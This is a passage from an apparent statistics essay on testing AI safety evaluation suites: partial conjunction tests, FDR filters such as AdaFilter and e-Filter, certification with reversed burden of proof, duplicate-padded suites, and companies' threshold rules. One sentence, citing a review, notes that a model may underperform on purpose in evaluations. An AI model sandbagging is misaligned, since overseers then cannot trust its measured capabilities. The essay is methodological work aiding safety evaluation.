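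Prompt families with their own prompts could meet this last condition. If checkpoints all answer the same randomly drawn prompts, an unlucky draw affects every one of them, so they don't meet the condition unless the evaluator treats the prompts as fixed.

In simulations, the weak guarantee mattered less than the theory might suggest. Wang and colleagues tested 10,000 units at a nominal FDR of 20%, with two to eight studies and several values of r. In 1% of the units, at least r effects were real. These are the averages, where "found" means the share of those units that the method detected:

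| Method | FDR, 80% of units have no effects | Found | FDR, 98% have none | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Bonferroni's rule | 1% | 29.5% | under 1% | 29.0% |
| Plain, Fisher's rule | 1% | 32.9% | under 1% | 32.7% |
| AdaFilter | 15% | 58.6% | 6% | 71.3% |
| Empirical Bayes (repfdr) | 33% | 59.4% | 14% | 24.3% |

AdaFilter also stayed below 20% when the units within each study came in correlated blocks of 1,000.

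### Rescaling, side information and empirical Bayes

AdaFilter relies on Bonferroni's rule, which doesn't pool moderate evidence. Dickhaus and colleagues developed CoFilter, which uses Fisher's method instead. It keeps only the units whose partial conjunction p-value is at most a cut-off τ, divides those p-values by τ, and corrects for the number of units kept. Ellis, Pecanka and Goeman (2018), in *Gaining power in multiple testing of interval hypotheses via conditionalization*, had earlier used the same idea for ordinary p-values that tend to be too large.

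Dividing by τ reduces power, so CoFilter increases power overall only if the filter removes enough units to compensate. Dickhaus and colleagues applied it to 953,241 genetic variants in eight studies of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. With r = 4 and a cut-off of τ = 0.1, only 1,973 variants remained, whereas uniformly distributed p-values would have left about 95,000. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each remaining variant is then about 48 times as high as it would be without filtering, even after accounting for the division by τ. For r = 2, 30,385 variants remained and the threshold is only about three times as high.

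In simulations with 50,000 units, CoFilter found more units with at least r real effects than AdaFilter did when such units made up 0.1% of the total, and fewer when they made up 1%. AdaFilter does badly when units with exactly r − 1 real effects greatly outnumber those with r or more, because the units with r − 1 effects pass its filter and make its threshold stricter.

The proof for CoFilter covers Fisher's rule with independent studies, when the p-values of true nulls are uniformly distributed or come from one particular family of distributions that give larger p-values. Safety evaluations use one-sided tests, and Dickhaus and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to those in general. When counts of unsafe responses are small, the rescaling can fail. If r = m = 2 and the model overwhelmingly fails one evaluation, the partial conjunction p-value is the p-value of the other.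 CoFilter then rescales that single p-value, and the result can be too small if the cut-off isn't a value the p-value can take.

ParFilter, the method in *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, divides the studies into groups and uses the results from one group to filter the units in another. It can also use other information to give more weight to units that look promising. In its main example, which looks for genes linked to autoimmune disease in one part of the thymus, this information is the activity of the same genes in another part. For prompt families, this information could be the failure rates of an earlier model. ParFilter still needs independent studies, but its FDR guarantee holds for any number of units, even if the units depend on each other, which is an advantage over AdaFilter.

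Empirical Bayes methods estimate the whole mixture of pass and fail patterns. With eight evaluations there are 256 patterns, and repfdr estimates the share of units with each pattern and the distribution of scores within it. It can then calculate the probability that a given unit fails fewer than r evaluations. This uses the data fully if the estimates are good, but it requires many estimates. Wang and colleagues attribute repfdr's FDR of 33% in their simulations to the number of parameters, since it failed to control the FDR mostly when there were many studies. Repfdr also found fewer of the real cases when dependence between units was stronger.

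### When the evaluations are dependent

AdaFilter, CoFilter and ParFilter all assume that a unit's evaluations are independent. Dey and colleagues simulated what happens when they aren't, using five studies, 10,000 units, r = 2 and a nominal FDR of 20%. They gave every pair of a unit's five test scores the same correlation and varied its size. In 98% of the units, none of the five effects was real, and in 1% at least two were. At moderate to high correlations, the FDR of all three filters exceeded 20%. It stayed below 20% for the plain method with Bonferroni's rule and for e-Filter, Dey and colleagues' own method. At every correlation, e-Filter had a relative power gain of nearly 20% over the plain method.

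e-Filter has the same structure as AdaFilter but converts F and S with a calibrator, a function that turns p-values into e-values. The calibrator is κx^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. A unit passes the filter if its converted F is above 1/γ, and e-Filter rejects its null hypothesis if its converted S is also above 1/γ. This is much stricter than requiring a p-value below γ, and the extra strictness allows for dependence.

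A second experiment gives exact figures. It averages over six combinations of r and the number of studies, with real effects of four to six standard errors and the same nominal FDR of 20%:

| Correlation | AdaFilter: FDR | e-Filter: FDR | Plain: FDR | e-Filter: found | Plain: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 89.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.4 | 25.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 89.8% | 76.1% |
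| 0.6 | 47.8% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| 0.8 | 70.8% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 90.5% | 78.2% |

The correlation between the English and Chinese versions of the same harmful requests was 0.66. At that level, about half of the units on AdaFilter's list could be false discoveries.

e-Filter's guarantee of validity under unknown dependence holds only under certain conditions. The proofs assume that the units are independent of each other and that F and S satisfy certain bounds when the null is true. They establish FDR control at the nominal level only as the number of units grows. They also require κ to be large enough. If the studies are almost perfectly correlated and most units have no real effects, κ has to be about 0.9, which makes the method extremely conservative. The theorems treat κ as fixed, but in the simulations Dey and colleagues chose the value that gave the most rejections. Averaging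 e-values within each unit is simpler and needs no assumption about any kind of dependence, but it found only 43% of the real cases in the second experiment.

The gain from e-Filter varied with r on real data. Dey and colleagues looked for genetic variants linked to LDL cholesterol in five studies that shared many participants, at a nominal FDR of 1%. For r = 2, e-Filter found 2,210 variants and the plain method found 1,955. For r = 5, they found 152 and 78, respectively.

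### When filtering does worse than the plain method

A filter is useful only if it removes many units, so it works best when nearly all of them pass every evaluation. Dey and colleagues tested this with studies that shared a control group. When 98% of the units had no real effects, e-Filter found 37.6% of the real cases, while the plain method with Bonferroni's rule found 19.6%. When 80% had none, e-Filter lost its advantage, finding 18.8% while the plain method found 19.5%.

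Safety evaluations could be much less favourable than that, because even the best models can fail the same hazards badly, as they did on privacy and impersonation in the comparison of 20 language models. If every unit has two failures this severe and r = 3, every F is practically zero, so the filter removes nothing and AdaFilter has the same threshold as the plain method with Bonferroni's rule. AdaFilter's threshold is never stricter than that, but it may still find less than the plain method with Fisher's rule.

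The other two methods can do worse than the plain method because they correct for the filter whether or not it helps. Suppose there are 1,000 units and the evaluator limits the FWER to 5%, so the plain method's Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005. With a cut-off of 0.1, CoFilter has a stricter threshold than this if it keeps more than 100 units. If it keeps 200, a Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.000025. e-Filter's threshold can be stricter still. If all 1,000 units pass the filter, even the best possible κ requires a partial conjunction p-value below about 0.0000014.

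### One model and one verdict

None of these methods helps an evaluator judging a single model. With one unit, AdaFilter's count is at most 1, so the threshold is 0.05 and the procedure is the same as the standard test with Bonferroni's rule. CoFilter is worse than the standard test with Fisher's rule, because with a cut-off of 0.1 it rejects only if the p-value is at most 0.005. An empirical Bayes method has no other units to use in estimating how common each pattern of failures is.

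Adding other models to the analysis doesn't help test a single model either. AdaFilter's threshold never rises above 0.05, so the standard test would reject any model that AdaFilter rejects. The checkpoint in the table above, which fails two evaluations by three standard errors, has a 43% chance of being detected when AdaFilter analyzes it with 999 clean checkpoints, compared with 83% when it is tested alone at the 5% level. Filtering recovers some of the power lost by testing many units, but testing a single model doesn't incur that loss. The single-model test is weak because it has to protect against r − 1 overwhelming failures, and other models' results can't show whether this model has them.

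## What a verdict supports in a safety decision

Suppose a test of one model rejects at r = 3. The evaluator can now say that the model fails at least three of the evaluations, using a procedure that wrongly says so at most 5% of the time. Whether to hold the model back is a further question. The step from "the test rejected" to "this model is too unsafe to release" needs four premises:

1. The base p-values are valid, and the combination rule suits their dependence.
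2. The evaluator fixed the evaluations, the tolerances and r before seeing the results.
3. A failure rate above the tolerance is unacceptable for each hazard.
4. Any three of the failures together are serious enough to block release.

A developer can dispute each of them.

### Objections to the four premises

The base p-values are easy to challenge because graders make mistakes. A larger r gives some protection against isolated faults. The validity proof lets r − 1 of the p-values take any value, so the test remains valid whether those are small because the model fails or because a grader is broken. If at most one evaluation is faulty, a rejection at r = 3 still establishes at least two real failures. But no choice of r protects against a fault that affects the whole suite, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged responses.

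The developer might also suspect that the evaluator picked r = 3 after seeing the results. Even so, the lower bound on the number of failures holds without any correction if the evaluator tested r = 1, 2 and 3 in order. But the evaluator does have to decide in advance how many failures block a release. Otherwise a critic could lower that number, or a developer could raise it, once the bound is known.

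Tolerances are harder to defend, because 5% is a judgment and the benchmark prompts may be much harder than ordinary use. The choice can heavily affect the verdict. With 11 unsafe responses in 100, the p-value is 0.011 at a tolerance of 5% but 0.091 at 7%. It is best to report the highest tolerance at which the test still rejects. A higher tolerance raises the p-value, and this evaluation on its own rejects at the 5% level for any tolerance up to about 6.3%. Someone who would accept 10% can then see that the verdict doesn't hold at their tolerance. For the whole suite, the evaluator can find the limit by scaling up all the tolerances together until the test stops rejecting.

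The last premise is the weakest. The test counts a tendency to give rude answers and a tendency to help with weapons as one failure each, so "at least three failures" may mean three minor problems. I see no statistical solution to this. The evaluator has to group hazards of similar severity before testing or stop using an unweighted count.

Testing at the 5% level does not mean that a verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong. With ten evaluations, r = 3 and Bonferroni's rule, a model with two overwhelming failures receives a false verdict 4.9% of the time, while a model with three failures of two standard errors each receives a correct one only 3.8% of the time, so a rejection alone barely distinguishes between the two models. This matters less in safety than in genetics because false verdicts fall almost entirely on models that are already bad.

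### What a failure to reject is worth

The same power figures show that a non-rejection is weak evidence that a model passes every evaluation. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model is exactly at the tolerance on all ten evaluations or that it fails three of them by two standard errors. The test fails to reject 99.997% of the time for the first model and 96.2% of the time for the second, so a non-rejection raises the probability that the model passes everything from 50% to only 51%.

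If the three possible failures are four standard errors strong, the test would detect them 82% of the time, and the same non-rejection raises the probability to 85%. A non-rejection is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the test could have detected the failures that matter, so evaluators should report the test's power alongside it.

Running each prompt only a few times makes the problem worse because the results also look good. Broadwater first ran each prompt only three times per model. All the models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99, and several had no failures on a large majority of the prompts. When he ran prompts 100 times, some of these models had clearly measurable failure rates.

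### Reversing the burden of proof

In the ordinary test, the model passes unless the data show otherwise. An evaluator who wants evidence of safety has to start by assuming that the model is unsafe. Feng and colleagues do this for a single evaluation, so they limit the chance of certifying an unsafe model to 5%, but not the chance of withholding a safe and useful one.

The same reversal works for a whole suite. Let $q_i$ be the p-value for the null hypothesis that the model fails evaluation i. It is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true rate were exactly at the tolerance. For continuous scores, $q_i$ is simply 1 − $p_i$. Certifying that the model fails fewer than r evaluations means showing that it passes at least m − r + 1, which is again a partial conjunction test. Bonferroni's rule gives

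$$q^{<r} = r\,q_{(m-r+1)},$$

with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the model really fails at least r evaluations, and pick r of them. To certify the model at the 5% level, the evaluator needs at least m − r + 1 values of q at or below 0.05/r. Only m − r evaluations lie outside the chosen r, so at least one of the chosen r must have a q that small. Each of them does with probability at most 0.05/r, so the probability of wrongly certifying the model is at most 5%, however the evaluations depend on one another.

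Take six evaluations with these values of q:

0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.008, 0.02, 0.30.

The evaluator starts with the weakest claim and stops at the first one that the data don't support:

| Claim | r | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most five failures | 6 | 6 × 0.001 | 0.006 |
| at most four | 5 | 5 × 0.003 | 0.015 |
| at most three | 4 | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| at most two | 3 | 3 × 0.008 | 0.024 |
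| at most one | 2 | 2 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
| none | 1 | 1 × 0.30 | 0.30 |

At the 5% level, the evaluator can certify that the model fails at most one evaluation, but not that it fails none. On the evaluation with a p-value of 0.30, the model did slightly better than the tolerance, but not by enough to rule out a true failure rate above it, so the p-value isn't a sign of failure.

Certification takes a lot of data when the tolerance is low. At a tolerance of 1%, 200 responses are too few to certify even one evaluation, because q is 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13 even when every response is safe. Certifying one evaluation takes at least 299 responses, all of them safe. To certify that the model fails fewer than three of ten evaluations, the evaluator needs q at or below 0.0167 on at least eight of them, which takes at least 408 responses on each of the eight, with no unsafe responses.

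### Models that get neither verdict

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.2% on all ten of those evaluations, one fifth of the tolerance. With 408 responses per evaluation, it gets the certificate only 2.4% of the time, because a single unsafe response keeps an evaluation from counting toward the certificate. The ordinary test almost never rejects this model. With 1,000 responses per evaluation, up to three can be unsafe, and the model gets the certificate 84% of the time.

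Worse models end up in the same position. In the running example, with p-values from 0.004 to 0.64, Bonferroni's rule doesn't establish three failures. The reversed test can't certify fewer than three, and it can't even certify one pass, since the smallest q is 0.36. Between them, the two tests say that the model fails between one and six evaluations. (Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the range is right at least 90% of the time.)

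This also happens in published work. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of the medical information that language models leave out, tested on only five models whether more intensive safety training goes with a larger gap between answers to laypeople and answers to physicians. The correlation was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.475. A second test, of whether the correlation was close enough to zero to ignore (between −0.30 and 0.30), gave a p-value of 0.38. The data were compatible with any correlation from −0.79 to 0.85, so they supported neither an effect nor its absence.

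A release policy therefore needs a rule for the case where neither test rejects. The rule could require more data, allow a limited release, or treat the model as if it had failed. The right default depends on the hazard and can't be derived from statistics.

Even a certificate covers only prompts like the ones in the suite. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety evaluation methods, points out that tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one. The model may underperform on purpose, or have a dangerous combination of abilities that nobody tested. A small q is not evidence against either possibility.

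### Choosing r

r should be 1 for grave hazards. If each evaluation covers a route to mass casualties, one real failure is enough to stop a release. The matching certificate is "no failures", which Bonferroni's formula supports only if every q is at or below 0.05.

A larger r makes sense for milder hazards where one odd evaluation could mislead, for example because of a badly written prompt set. But raising r reduces power, which fell from 64% at r = 1 to 23% at r = 2 in the earlier example with three moderate failures. I would seldom go above r = 2 just to guard against a misleading evaluation, because checking a suspicious one by hand takes less work than collecting enough data to recover the lost power.

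When a suite mixes grave and mild hazards, no single r suits both, and separate tests work better. In a suite of six, the evaluator could test the one grave hazard alone at the 2.5% level and run a partial conjunction test with r = 2 on the other five at 2.5%. The chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%. A failure of two standard errors on the grave hazard has a 52% chance of being detected, compared with 35% if Bonferroni's rule divides the 5% equally among all six. A rejection in the separate test also identifies the hazard, which a rejection in a partial conjunction test doesn't.

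Weights are another option, and closed testing can handle them. If the grave hazard has a weight of 5 and the other five evaluations have a weight of 1 each, the total is 10. A lower bound on the weight of the failed evaluations is 10 minus the weight of the heaviest group of passes that closed testing doesn't reject. With the p-values of the running example and Fisher's rule, closed testing finds at least three failures, whichever evaluation tests for the grave hazard. But the weighted bound depends on which one it is. If it is the evaluation with p = 0.011, which closed testing identifies as a failure, the bound is 7. If it is the one with p = 0.018, the model might still pass it, and the bound is 3. The weights are as arguable as the tolerances, but they are stated explicitly, whereas a plain count assumes equal weights without saying so.

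### Suites padded with near-duplicates

Any rule that counts evaluations depends on how someone divided the hazards into evaluations. Suppose a critic of the model adds two exact copies of the evaluation with p = 0.004 to the six in the running example. Bonferroni's p-values for r = 1, 2 and 3 become 8 × 0.004 = 0.032, 7 × 0.004 = 0.028 and 6 × 0.004 = 0.024, so the bound rises from one failure to three without any new data.

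The test is still valid because Bonferroni's rule allows any dependence, and the count is true because a model that fails one of the three copies fails them all. But a reader would take the count to mean distinct failures.

A developer can also pad the suite to get the opposite effect. Adding seven copies of the evaluation with p = 0.64 brings the total to 13. The p-value at r = 1 is then 13 × 0.004 = 0.052, which is above 0.05, so the test no longer establishes even one failure.

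Adding copies of an evaluation can also make the certificate sound better without strengthening it. In the example with q from 0.001 to 0.30, adding six copies of the best evaluation leaves the claim at "at most one failure", but that is now one of 12 evaluations instead of one of six. Setting r as a share of the suite would reward this duplication.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) address the same problem in capability rankings. They give less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions closely resemble those of many others. When they duplicated existing benchmarks along with their scores, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under theirs. They also warn against simply deleting a related benchmark, because it can still supply a new measurement.

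Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how much deletion could lose. Of the harmful requests that got an unsafe response in at least one of five wordings, testing a single wording found 53% on average across their models, and testing three found 85%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, testing a single wording found only 37%.

For a partial conjunction test, the best remedy is to pool each family of related evaluations into a single p-value, which keeps the duplicates but counts them once. The calculation has to treat the original request as the unit. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, does this for its confidence intervals. Every translation and template made from one seed request shares its content, so the paper resamples whole families 2,000 times instead of individual rows. An evaluator could similarly call a request unsafe if any of its wordings gets an unsafe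 response, and test the share of such requests. That share is higher than the failure rate for any one wording, so it needs its own tolerance.

Applying Bonferroni's rule inside each family is simpler but can lose power. It would triple the p-value of the copied evaluation to 0.012. The smallest of the six p-values is then 0.011, and 6 × 0.011 = 0.066, so no failures are established.

### Threshold rules at AI companies

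METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. One early threshold closely resembled "at least r of m".

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set a threshold for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own. The threshold was a "50% aggregate success rate" on a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. An appendix defines this rate as the share of tasks passed, not the average success rate across tries, and counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. With the five tasks that the appendix lists as placeholders, a model would reach the threshold by passing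 at least three.

Success is the bad outcome here, so a model "fails" such an evaluation by succeeding too often. Anthropic's reason for accepting one success in ten was that a model with a 10% success rate could probably improve easily. If we take 10% as the tolerance, we can compare the count with a partial conjunction test on the same 50 attempts. For r = 3, Bonferroni's rule needs at least four successes in ten on each of three tasks. The table shows how often each rule would flag a model with the same true success rate on all five tasks, assuming independent attempts:

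| True success rate | Anthropic's count | Partial conjunction test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 99% | 1.5% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 96% |

The simple count is clearly a better warning sign than the partial conjunction test, which would miss a model three times out of four when that model succeeds 30% of the time. The count raises many false alarms at 5%, but Anthropic wanted a safety margin and called its threshold conservative.

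Staying below the threshold was still weak evidence of safety. A model with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all ten attempts with probability q = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. To certify that fewer than three tasks have a success rate of 10% or more, the evaluator would need at least 39 attempts without a success on each of three tasks. Running 39 attempts on each of the five tasks would take 195 attempts instead of 50. At the policy's maximum of roughly $1,000 per attempt, this would cost about $195,000 instead of $50,000.

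The rule lasted about a year. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the threshold became a "checkpoint", which prompted more evaluation but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic also stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds, which reverses the burden of proof but uses an argument rather than a p-value.

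The July 2026 version goes further. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, and it commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Each threshold has its own safeguards, so crossing even one matters, which corresponds to r = 1.

A drawback of the change is that outsiders can't check an argument the way they can check whether a model passed three of five tasks. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was getting harder and needed judgments "more subjective than we would like". But the old rule was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its evaluations by the time it reviewed its first year under the policy.

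Newer assessments still contain numerical rules. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls a result on two long virology tasks notable if the score is above 0.80. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another evaluation tests whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Even the lower of its two concern levels requires the model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens using at least one method. The model did so for one of the ten.

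The second rule is a count with r = m, so a single miss keeps the model below the threshold. Both rules compare observed results directly with a cut-off, so a score of 0.81 counts as above 0.80 even though a second run might score below 0.80. Anthropic also doubts the DNA evaluation's grader, which may reject approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

A third evaluation, on designing RNA sequences, scores the model by its mean result. The mean has to beat the 75th percentile of human participants to reach the first benchmark, and the best participant to reach the second. On the task of predicting how well sequences work, the mean passed the first benchmark, and one attempt scored higher than the best participant. If someone misusing the model can try many times and recognize a good result, the best attempt may matter more than the mean.

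None of these rules decides the matter alone. Anthropic calls the automated evaluations "necessary but not sufficient" and combines them with tests in which experts try to misuse the model. When neither verdict is available, Anthropic applies the safeguards by default. It does this for the question of whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, where the card says it is hard to be fully confident either way.

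Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach the more serious threshold, which concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that this conclusion depends mostly on the model's weak strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance in the sessions with human testers. Counting failed evaluations would not have identified these weaknesses.

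No published safety assessment appears to use a partial conjunction test. Anthropic compares each result with a threshold specific to that result, and earlier uses of the test in language processing and tumour imaging did not involve deciding whether a model was safe to release.
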